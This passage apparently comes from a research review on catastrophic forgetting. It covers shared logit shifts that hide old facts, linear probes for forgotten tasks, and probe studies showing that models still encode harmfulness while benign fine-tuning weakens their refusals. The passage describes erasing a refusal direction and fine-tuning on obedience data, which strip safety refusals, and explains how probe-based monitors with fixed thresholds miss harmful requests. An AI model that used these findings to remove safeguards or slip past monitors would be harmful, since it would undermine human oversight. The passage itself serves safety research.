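| Freezing the lowest layers and stopping early | 44% |
| Replaying 20 percent of the old data | 77% |

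Freezing layers scores twice as high as the best competing method, but the model still gets more than half of the old questions wrong, so much of the disruption must arise in the unfrozen layers. Freezing worked better in the safety example. The ten obedience examples raised harmful compliance to 80 percent with the lowest three layers frozen, but to only 1.2 percent with the lowest six frozen. Zheng and colleagues caution that they don't offer freezing as a defence against attacks.

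The importance of the lowest layers seems to conflict with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that resetting the highest layers of image classifiers recovered much of the lost accuracy. The two findings may be compatible, because later layers can amplify a small early change, as they did in Wu's experiments.

### Old facts that return without retraining

A model sometimes regains lost performance while it is still training on the new material. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024), a language model's general ability fell and then recovered as it trained on medical text. Such a recovery is hard to interpret if the new text overlaps with what the model already knew. Palit and colleagues avoided this problem by again using invented biographies.

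In the experiment, 4,000 people were each assigned six attributes, and the possible answers for every attribute were split into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. A small transformer learned all the facts about both groups, then trained only on 500 new people whose answers came from group B's half.

The model's recall of group B barely changed at first. Its recall of group A fell to 53 percent by step 30, climbed back to 93 percent, and then declined slowly to 75 percent, although the fine-tuning data contained no facts about group A. When the new people's answers came from both halves instead, recall of the old facts declined slowly from the start.

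### Why all the old hidden states move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced the collapse, recovery and erosion in a much smaller network, called an associative memory. It links each key (a subject and the question about it) to a value (the answer). The key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where all keys share the vector $\mu$, $e_i$ is a random vector specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Questions put to a language model share structure in a similar way, since "The hometown of Ada is" and "The hometown of Ben is" differ only in the name.

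The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization step then rescales it to a fixed length, and a readout turns the result into logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

When the network trains on a new fact $b$, gradient descent adjusts $W_1$ to move that fact's hidden state against its error $\delta_b$. But $W_1$ also produces every other hidden state. With $n$ new facts, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ therefore moves at the rate

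$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error on the new facts. The approximation works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed.

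This shared shift hides group A because of its direction. All the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, so the shift raises that half's scores for old questions as well as new ones. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, the hidden states for old questions still moved together almost as far, but the shift pushed the scores towards that half only a tenth as strongly, and the collapse disappeared.

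### A worked example

Suppose a model has learned that Ada comes from Lyon, and only four answers are possible. Lyon and Turin are in the old half, and Quito and Hanoi are in the new half. Fine-tuning then adds 6 to the logits of both Quito and Hanoi.

| Answer | Logit before | Probability before | Logit with bonus | Probability with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 6 | 86.2% | 6 | 8.9% |
| Turin | 4 | 11.7% | 4 | 1.2% |
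| Quito | 2 | 1.6% | 8 | 65.7% |
| Hanoi | 1 | 0.6% | 7 | 24.2% |

The model now answers Quito, and an accuracy test would count the fact as forgotten. But Lyon's score is still 2 higher than Turin's. Subtracting 6 from the scores for Quito and Hanoi restores the original probabilities. The same subtraction works for everyone else's hometown, and it requires no information about where anyone comes from.

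Erosion, by contrast, changes each fact separately. Suppose training had also lowered Lyon's logit to 3, but only for Ada. Subtracting the bonus would then leave Turin ahead by 4 to 3, and nobody could correct that without knowing that Ada comes from Lyon.

The associative memory behaved like the first case. At its worst, it got only 17 percent of the group A facts right, but it still ranked the correct answer first within the old half for 93 percent of the group A facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the update to $W_1$ that acts on the shared vector $\mu$, recall returned to 100 percent.

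### Why training withdraws the shift

The recovery depends on normalization, which gives every hidden state a fixed length. When the shared part of a hidden state grows, the part specific to each fact therefore shrinks. Early in fine-tuning, this reduces the loss because the specific parts of the new facts still strongly favor wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, those parts favor the right answers, and the large shared part weakens their effect. Gradient descent then shrinks the shared part for both old and new facts.

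Palit and colleagues derive an equation for the length of the shift, $s$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the length of the fact-specific part. The term $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answer over the network's current prediction, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific part.

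At first $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive, and the shift begins. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls to about zero, because the shared direction can move probability to the correct half but can't pick an answer within it. From then on, the shift grows while $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once it turns positive. Without normalization, the $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ term vanishes, and that version of the network never recovered the old facts.

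The collapse comes before the recovery because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each one. The average error enters every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while a single fact's own error enters its hidden state with weight $1/n$. In the main simulations, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 new facts, the first weight is 64 times the second.

Nothing reverses the fact-specific changes. Because keys overlap by chance, training on new facts moves each old hidden state slightly towards the answers of the new facts that resemble it, and these movements accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the network got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random new key. This erosion comes from the training signal itself, unlike the noise-driven drift that Luo and colleagues found in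 their grammar.

Preventing the shift doesn't prevent lasting forgetting. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction at every training step, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45 percent of the old facts, compared with 51 percent without the block. Replaying a few old facts also reduced the temporary collapse more than the lasting forgetting. With 16 of the 128 old facts in every batch, recall of the others rose from 17 to 50 percent at its lowest point, but final recall rose only from 54 to 62 percent.

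### Tests in transformers

In the small transformers, Palit and colleagues measured how the logits had changed for each old fact and split the change into an average over all group A facts about the same attribute and a remainder specific to the fact. Subtracting the average at the worst point of the collapse raised recall from 53 to 99 percent. The average is the same for every person's hometown, so subtracting it could not have added information about which hometown belongs to which person.

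The recovery starts when the model has learned enough of the new facts, not after a fixed number of steps. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the worst point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts at that point. The threshold was higher with fewer new people. With 125 instead of 500, the model had learned 89 percent of the new facts before the old ones began to return.

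These transformers were designed to meet the conditions for a collapse. OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, with about a billion parameters, was the harder test. Palit and colleagues tracked its answers on 422 real-world facts, and it initially got 87 percent right. In one set of runs, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, to whom they had randomly assigned real employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they used real but little-known products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer to any of the tracked facts.

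With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then gradually declined, as in the small models. With real products, it declined and never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the answer can be guessed from the subject. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, but a car model's name gives some clue to its maker. The shared direction therefore continues to help with the products, so training does not push the model to remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

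They then tried to remove the shift from the weights. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which responds to one direction of the input and changes the output along one direction. The largest piece is the update's top singular direction. If the new facts mostly produce the same error along the shared key, that piece should contain much of the shift. They removed it from the update to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's layers. As a control, they instead subtracted a random piece of the same size. The table shows how many of the old facts the model recalled afterward.

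| New facts | Step | After fine-tuning | Top direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The random control shows that the size of the edit doesn't explain the recovery. But the edit might merely have undone part of the fine-tuning, especially since recall of the new facts at step 400 fell from 90 to 40 percent for the people and from 100 to 66 percent for the products. So Palit and colleagues also compared each edited model with the ordinary model at the point in training when both recalled equally many new facts. For the products, when both recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones and the ordinary model 73 percent. The edit therefore did more than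 undo part of the fine-tuning. The recovery also shows that old facts can remain hidden for a whole training run without being erased.

### Compliance as a possible shared shift

Fine-tuning could weaken refusal in the same way. If every answer in the new data complies with the request, training might raise the logit for complying by the same amount on all requests. Suppose a model's logit for refusing is 4 above its logit for complying when a request is harmful, and 6 below when it is harmless. A shift of 7 towards compliance would make the model comply with both. But the gap of 10 between the two kinds of request would remain, so reversing the shift would restore the refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests. If training had closed the gap instead, no uniform shift could make the model refuse harmful requests while still complying with harmless ones.

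The ten obedience examples nearly meet the conditions for a shared shift. As Zheng and colleagues describe them, the prompts open with a fixed command to execute an instruction, and the answers open with a declaration of obedience, so the new answers were concentrated in one place. The harmful test requests began with the same command, so the new and old prompts had a large component in common.

The comparison is still only an analogy. Palit and colleagues tested facts, not refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested refusal, but in that test they looked only at the model's answers and did not check whether its hidden states for harmful requests had moved together. Even if those states had moved together, further benign fine-tuning might not bring the refusals back. Complying is the right response to every request in benign data, so the shift might keep helping, as it did with the real products.

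Refusal training could also produce a shared shift in the opposite direction, with new refusals hiding the model's earlier harmful answers. The ordinary examples in the training mix would counteract a uniform shift, because training on them rewards compliance. Researchers could test either possibility by subtracting the average change in logits across harmful requests, as Palit and colleagues did for facts about the same attribute, and checking whether the earlier behaviour returns.

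## What linear probes show about forgotten tasks

Subtracting an average shift brings back an old behaviour only if the damage is a shift of that kind. A linear probe can find retained information after more complicated changes, because it doesn't depend on the network's own readout. Most studies that probe for forgotten tasks use image classifiers, where an old task, such as telling ten kinds of object apart, is easy to define and score. The probe often does far better at the old task than the network itself. But a probe might do just as well on hidden states from a network that never learned the old task, and researchers disagree about how much of the apparent retention this explains.

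### How to fit and score a probe

The researcher freezes the network, runs the old task's training examples through it, and records the hidden state $h(x)$ at one layer for each example $x$. The probe gives every class $c$ a score and picks the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \left(w_c^\top h(x) + b_c\right).$$

Fitting changes only the probe's weights $w_c$ and $b_c$. The probe's score is its accuracy on test examples not used for fitting.

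Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, turned this into a measure of forgetting. Let $\theta_A$ again stand for the network just after it learns old task $A$, and $\theta_{AB}$ for the network after later training. The researcher fits the best linear classifier to each network's hidden states, using the old task's training data both times, and measures its test accuracy, $\text{Probe}_A$. Representation forgetting is the difference:

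$$\text{Probe}_A(\theta_A) - \text{Probe}_A(\theta_{AB}).$$

If later training only reordered or rotated the coordinates of every hidden state in the same way, the network's accuracy would collapse, but representation forgetting would be zero.

### Large losses in output, small losses in the probe

Davari and colleagues repeated Ramasesh and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers and two sets of five categories. The network's accuracy on the first five categories fell from about 85 to 64 percent. The table shows their probe scores beside the earlier study's CKA scores for three of the network's six blocks of layers.

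| Block | Probe before second task | Probe after second task | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| Fifth | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| Sixth | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In the fifth block, the relations among the hidden states changed drastically, but the probe's score fell by only about one point. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence of erasure.

The gap was wider in a longer sequence of ten tasks with ten classes each. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82 to 21 percent, but a probe fitted to the final network still reached 65 percent. In a network four times as wide, output accuracy was also 21 percent, but probe accuracy was 70.5 percent. Davari and colleagues concluded that in many common cases the representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

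They trained some networks with a loss that rewards similar hidden states for images of the same class. As these networks went on to train on other classes, probe accuracy on the first task dropped and then rose again. The networks must have learned features from the later tasks that also helped with the first one. If so, a good probe score at the end doesn't show that a network kept what it learned from the first task.

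### The probe's score before the task

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, made this into a general objection. A network trained on photographs learns features that help to classify objects it has never seen. A probe for an old task can succeed on those generic features alone, so Hess and colleagues compare its score with one from before the network learned the task. If $P_{\text{before}}$, $P_{\text{learned}}$ and $P_{\text{final}}$ are the probe's accuracy just before the task, just after it, and after later training, then

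$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{P_{\text{learned}} - P_{\text{final}}}{P_{\text{learned}} - P_{\text{before}}}.$$

A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline matters. Two networks learn to tell five kinds of bird apart, a task on which guessing would score 20 percent. Both then train on something else.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before the bird task | 70% | 40% |
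| Probe accuracy after the bird task | 90% | 90% |
| Probe accuracy after later training | 70% | 70% |
| Share kept, counting from guessing | 71% | 71% |
| Share kept, counting from before the bird task | 0% | 60% |

The first network has lost everything that training on the bird task added to the probe's score, while the second has kept more than half of that gain. Yet Davari and colleagues' formula gives both networks the same loss, 20 points, and both seem to have kept most of what they knew when the probe's score is compared with guessing.

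The network's own output rarely needs this correction. Before the network trains on a task, its readout for that task is untrained, so its output starts at chance. Comparing absolute drops in performance therefore makes the hidden states look more durable than the output, even when both lose everything they gained.

Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 tasks in turn, each with five classes of photographs. For all but the first few tasks, the accuracy gained from learning a task soon almost disappeared, whether they measured it from the network's output or with a linear probe. To find out why the first few tasks seemed to last longer, they trained more networks on the same sequence, each with one task left out. Just after the sixth task, the probe for that task scored 13.2 points higher on the network that had learned it than on the one that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence,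 the difference was 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.0. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. The apparent memory of the early tasks was therefore mostly information that the network also learned from other tasks.

Comparing the network with one trained without the task is a stricter test than comparing its final score with its score from before the task. The final score could be higher entirely because of later tasks, but the comparison network also learns generic features from those tasks.

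They also checked whether the network had lost features useful for other tasks. They saved a copy after every task and fitted one probe to the hidden states of all the copies together. On a task that none of the copies had trained on, this probe scored 36.5 points above a probe on an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points for a probe on the final network alone. The difference remained when they compressed the combined hidden states to the size of a single network's, so the final network had lost useful features.

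*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main result with a different set of images, split into ten tasks. Across five runs, the accuracy of a probe for the fifth task quickly fell back to about its level before the network learned that task.

A probe's score is valid even if the information it reads didn't come from training on the old task. The information is in the hidden states, and anyone who wants the network to do the old task again can use it. But to tell whether later training erased what the old task taught, researchers need to compare the score with a baseline from before the network trained on that task. For the same reason, probes for surviving safety training need a comparison with the model before that training.

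### Old tasks that look like unseen ones

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Heads collapse, features stay* by studying where the hidden states lie. They call a drop in the network's own accuracy "shallow forgetting" and a drop in a refit probe's accuracy "deep forgetting". French similarly used "shallow" for forgetting that is easy to reverse.

Their main finding is that replaying a small stock of old examples was enough to protect the probe's accuracy, but protecting the network's own accuracy took a much larger stock. In a narrow network that replayed 5 percent of the old images, output accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points and probe accuracy by 26. When each task had its own readout, the losses were 18 and 15 points, so much of the gap came from old and new classes competing for one readout.

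They attribute the gap to the readout training on so few old examples. The network pulls the hidden states of these examples into tight clusters, which many different boundaries can separate perfectly. The boundary that training finds may cut through the much wider spread of old images outside the stock. A probe fitted to all the old training data doesn't have this problem.

Lanzillotta and colleagues took the directions that the network was currently using to tell its classes apart and measured how far other classes' average hidden states extended along them. Without replay, shortly after a change of task, the old classes extended no further than classes the network had never seen. Any remaining trace of the old classes lay in other directions, where weight decay gradually shrinks it. In their theory, which assumes that training has already converged, the average hidden state of an old class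 shrinks by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ over $t$ steps. With the learning rate ($\eta = 0.1$) and weight decay ($\lambda = 0.0001$) from one of their main experiments, it would halve about every 69,000 steps.

Networks with broad pretraining seem to be an exception, but the evidence conflicts. Lanzillotta and colleagues report almost no deep forgetting in pretrained image networks, even with very little replay. Hess and colleagues also started from a pretrained network, but without replay they found that it quickly lost its initial generality. The choice of baseline may also make forgetting look small. If the probe already scores high after pretraining, training on a new task can improve the score only slightly, so there is little improvement to lose.

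*Learn or Recall?* (2023) supports this explanation for language models. It found that pretrained models resist forgetting over a series of classification tasks, and traced this resistance to pretraining and the transformer architecture. By its probing measure, most methods for learning tasks in sequence added no new knowledge to these models, so a high probe score at the end of the series mostly reflects pretraining.

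### A reply to the objection

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, accept that a successful probe doesn't prove that task knowledge survives, so they combine probes with two other kinds of evidence. Their network learned ten tasks of ten image classes each, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8 percent to zero. Guessing among that task's ten classes would have scored 10 percent, so the network must have been predicting other classes, much as Palit and colleagues' networks tended to give new answers. A refit probe on the last block of layers scored 46.8 percent, down from 61.6 percent just after the first task.

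Their first additional evidence is that copies of the network saved after each task still perform as well as they did when saved. This is true of any unchanged file, so it is not evidence about the weights of the final network. For the second, they froze everything except the readout, trained a new linear readout on the first task, and got 41.5 percent, which they describe as recovering about three quarters of the original accuracy. (Elsewhere they give the original accuracy as 63.0 percent, which would make it two thirds.) But a new linear readout on frozen hidden states is a refit probe, so the generic-features objection fully applies to it.

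Trivedi and Melwani's layer-by-layer results strengthen the objection. A probe on the first block scored 64.5 percent just after the first task and 66.7 percent after the other nine, both higher than the 54.8 percent the whole network had scored. They suggest that the later tasks refined the early features. If so, part of the final score comes from those tasks. A network trained only on those nine tasks would show how much, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

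### Frozen probes, refit probes and realignment

All the probes so far are refit probes. A frozen probe is a harder test, because the old classifier works only if the information stays where it was. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used both kinds of probe on a language model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe and to 0.792 with the refit probe.

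The paper warns against dividing the frozen probe's loss of 0.150 into 0.072 from lost information and 0.078 from information that only moved. A network may store the same information in two places. If training destroys the copy that the frozen probe uses, a refit probe can switch to the other one. The frozen probe would then fail because of a real loss that the refit probe doesn't detect.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, kept the old probe but first used a linear map, $Wh + b$, to convert the new hidden states back to the old arrangement. They fitted the map so that each old training image's new hidden state landed as close as possible to its earlier one, then applied it to test images. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a refit probe could in principle match anything this method achieves.

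One experiment used ten image classes split into two tasks. Ordinary training on the second task cut the network's accuracy on the first from 93 to 67 percent. Translation restored most, but not all, of the frozen probe's accuracy. Recovery was complete only with a method that also trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs, and that network's accuracy on the first task had barely fallen, from 91.4 to 90.8 percent. Over a sequence of ten tasks, translation recovered slightly less as training went on, with both ordinary training and a replay-based method.

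Filus and colleagues also looked for finer-grained losses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features from a large set. These features often correspond to recurring visual patterns, such as fur. Many features that had been active on the first task's images stopped activating after the second task, and translation reactivated a large share of them. No feature was completely lost by their test, but the test is very strict. A feature counted as lost only if translation failed to reactivate it and a classifier trained to detect it never did so correctly. They acknowledge that a feature just above this threshold may be only marginally recoverable.

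The generic-features objection applies to translation too. Fitting the map requires the old network's hidden states for the old training images, so the map contains information about the old task. A fair comparison would involve fitting the same kind of map to a network that had never learned the task, then measuring how well the old probe works after translation.

Luo and colleagues fitted probes only to sequences that used the kept rules of their artificial grammar, so that the probes could not learn the deleted rules. They then tested the probes on sequences that used the deleted rules. A probe could succeed only if the network still represented a deleted rule in the same way as its kept synonyms.

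### What a probe can learn by itself

A flexible enough probe can learn a task even if the network never represented it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

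| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it was also far better at memorising random labels. Even the linear probe got 71 percent of those right. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A change in probe accuracy during fine-tuning may likewise reflect a change in how easily the probe can memorise labels from the hidden states.

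The random labels have to preserve the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when inserted into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting how early a state came. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position, so the controls could still use position to predict the labels. The probes trained on the real labels still did better.

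*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption, used in control tasks, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Hidden states that clearly identify each word also make random labels easier to learn, so low selectivity may partly reflect this information in the hidden states.

Control tasks also can't replace the comparison that Hess and colleagues ask for. A control task shows how much a probe could have memorised, but not when the network acquired the features the probe relies on. A highly selective probe may still be using features the network had before it was trained on the old task.

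### Information that a network holds but may not use

When a probe succeeds at an old task that the network fails, the probe supplies a readout, trained on the old task's labels, that the network lacks. The network may be unable to use the same information. Researchers often test whether the network uses it by deleting the direction that the probe found and checking whether the network's performance drops.

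*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test doesn't work. Its experiments mostly use small networks trained on simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the same layer, and it did as well as the original in nearly every case. To see why, suppose a network stores the value $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe reads $y$ perfectly. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs $y$.

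Jiang instead keeps deleting directions and refitting the probe until no linear probe does better than chance, and only then measures the damage. As a control, Jiang deletes the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy from this procedure, but less than 3 percent from the random deletions. So these models used the information that a probe could decode. But deleting it did the most harm at a different layer from the one where a probe decoded it best.

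A forgotten task is harder to test this way because the network's accuracy on it is already low and cannot fall much further. A researcher could instead delete the readable information, retrain the network on the old task, and check whether it relearns more slowly than an otherwise identical network that kept the information.

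## What probes show when a model stops refusing

When a chat model stops refusing, a probe can test whether it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe can also test whether the model is about to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal itself and found a direction in the hidden states that controls it in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. But refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to each other than to the directions for refusing requests beyond the model's abilities.

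A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. A chat model's input is the user's request followed by a few fixed template tokens that hand the turn to the model. At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model accepted had hidden states close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its answer, the accepted harmful requests had hidden states closer to those of accepted harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented their harmfulness.

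### The same probes on 138 fine-tuned models

If benign fine-tuning weakens refusal, the model may have stopped recognising harmful requests, or it may still recognise them and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested which happens in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted probes to safety-trained models at both tokens, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions of the same models.

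The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using LoRA. They trained each model three times on each of five benign datasets, which gave 120 models. They also fully fine-tuned two of the eight, which gave another 18. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contain general instructions with answers. The other two contain school maths problems and medical exam questions. Each run lasted 200 steps and used 1,600 examples.

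The type of training data strongly affected whether models kept refusing. Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after equally long training on maths problems it still refused. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points. This happened in 84 of the 138 models, and all but three of those 84 had been trained on general instructions.

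They fitted two probes for every layer, one at the request's last token and one at the template's last token, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then tested the probes on 288 other requests of each kind. One of their metrics is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

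At the request's last token, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. With their original thresholds, the probes still classified at least 97.7 percent of requests correctly. In the models with weakened refusal, fine-tuning had typically moved the hidden states at this token by about half the distance between the average harmful and average harmless states. But harmful and harmless requests were still as far apart along the probe's direction as before.

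### How the gap can shrink while the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay near 1 while the two groups move much closer together. To measure the distance between them, Cao and colleagues use

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average score and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. Retention is a fine-tuned model's $d'$ divided by the $d'$ of the safety-trained model it came from, so a value of 1 means that nothing was lost.

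Retention at the request's last token ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the models with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the average scores shrank to 0.53 times its original size, and the spread grew to 1.30 times its original size.

To illustrate the effects of these changes, suppose that harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 8, with a spread of 1 in each group and a threshold halfway between the two averages. For the last two rows, suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

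| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 0 |
| Average harmful score | 8 | 4.24 |
| Spread | 1 | 1.30 |
| $d'$ | 8 | 3.3 |
| AUROC | above 0.9999 | 0.989 |
| Harmful requests below the old threshold of 4 | 0.003% | 43% |

The ranking is still nearly perfect, but a monitor with the old threshold would miss almost half of the harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would reduce the error rate to about 5 percent in each group. (The example retains 0.41 of the original $d'$, slightly more than the reported 0.38, because the reported gap, spread and retention are separate medians.)

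The real models behaved much like this. At the template's last token, AUROC never fell below 0.981. But in the models with weakened refusal, the old threshold missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests, though it never flagged a harmless one.

The gap shrank because the harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, some much further than others, while the harmless ones stayed where they were. A uniform push towards compliance, like the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found for facts, can't explain this, because it would have moved both groups equally.

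### Which requests get through

The harmful requests that moved furthest were mostly the ones the model answered. To compare models, Cao and colleagues rescaled the scores so that, before fine-tuning, the average harmless request scored 0 and the average harmful request scored 1. In the models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests they answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, and those they still refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests still scored 0.95. The safety-trained models' scores were poor predictors of which requests would later be answered, so the answered requests were not mainly borderline cases.

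However, a request's score only loosely predicts how the model responds. In one Llama model trained on Alpaca, the score of a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template's last token, and the model answered it. The score of a request about stealing personal information stayed at about 1, and the model refused it. The score of a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a warning instead of its usual refusal.

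Across all 138 models, retention at the template's last token was lower when harmful compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The relationship also held among the versions of each model, but the same retention can correspond to quite different behaviour in different models. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B had retention of only 0.42 to 0.50, although their harmful compliance had risen by at most 8 points. Versions of Qwen3 32B with weakened refusal had higher retention, 0.57 to 0.76, although their compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points.

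In the 40 LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues followed over time, the probe's separation changed before the answers did. After 25 of the 200 steps, the runs that would end with weakened refusal had a median retention of 0.50 at the template's last token, close to their final 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of an eventual 22 points. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, behaviour changed long before the hidden states lost information. The two results are compatible because the model prepares its answer at the template's last token, and at the request's last token there was no loss at any point in the LoRA runs.

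### Testing the probes themselves

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other kinds of probe and other sets of requests. In the table, the number before each slash is the median retention for models with weakened refusal, and the number after it is the median for the other models.

| Test | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
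| Refit linear probe | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Harmful and harmless requests of equal length | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
| Safe and unsafe requests with similar wording | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Requests from new sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Control: probe for request length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

Refitting the probe raised retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67, so part of the apparent loss was information that had moved to where the frozen probe could not detect it. But even with the refit probe, a third of the separation was missing.

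Some change at this token is likely after any fine-tuning, since the model computes the first word of its answer there. Cao and colleagues measured this general change with the control in the last row. They fitted probes to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its group, which has nothing to do with harm, and these probes lost separation too. The harmfulness probes lost more separation than the length probes where refusal weakened, and less where it survived. General disturbance can therefore explain part of the drop, but not why the drop follows the loss of refusal so closely.

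The near-perfect scores at the request's last token depend partly on the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could benefit from differences in style. When Cao and colleagues tested on collections not used to train the probes, AUROC against ordinary requests was between 0.83 and 0.96 even before fine-tuning. In this test, retention at the request's last token was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusal, a real loss but much smaller than the one at the template's last token.

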